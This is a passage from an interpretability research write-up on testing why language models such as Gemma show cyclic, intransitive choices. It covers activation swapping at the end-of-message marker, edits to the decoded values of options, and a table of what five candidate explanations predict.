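Where researchers swap activations also matters, because Gemma seems to store its choice at the marker that closes the user's message. When Gilg and colleagues copied the activations there from a prompt with the same two tasks in reverse order, Gemma's choice reversed 84% of the time in one set of tests. It still changed 31% of the time when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. A swap at the marker could therefore transfer a choice the model has already made. It would be better to edit the activations at the tokens that describe each option, in a layer early enough that the model can still use them.

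Researchers would also need to check that the edit left other information intact. If it also made the model represent the athlete as old, his age rather than his decoded value could explain a change in the choice. The same edit should reverse choices in ordinary transitive triads. If it has no effect on those, as may happen with Qwen, its failure on a cyclic triad is weak evidence about the cause of the cycle.

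### What the five explanations predict

The two interventions give different results under the five explanations of a cycle. In the table, swapping means exchanging the decoded values of the top and bottom options:

| Explanation | After removing answer-format bias | After swapping values |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering with noise | average margins follow the ranking, as they did before | all average margins follow the new values |
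| One ordering with answer-format bias | choices follow the ranking | margins shift with the values, but the bias remains |
| Evaluation depends on the pair | the cycle remains | the effect varies from pair to pair |
| Several orderings | the cycle remains unless the bias selects the ordering | only prompts that use the decoded ordering respond |
| No ordering | no consistent movement towards the ranking | no consistent effect |

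Moving a value between prompts is a more direct test of whether an option's value depends on the alternative. In the earlier example, the athlete has a value of 1.4 beside the executive but only 0.1 beside the old woman, whose value is 0.2. Researchers could insert his value from the first prompt into the second. If this difference in his value causes the cycle, the model should then choose him over the old woman, and the cycle should disappear. If an answer-format bias caused the cycle, his value would already be the same in both prompts and the transfer would change nothing. The transfer would also do nothing if the model compared people by several attributes without giving each person a single value.

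If the model has several orderings, researchers need to find what determines which one it uses, such as a persona or a feature of the wording. Holding that factor fixed across all three prompts should make the choices transitive, and changing it should shift the choices on many pairs in line with another ordering.
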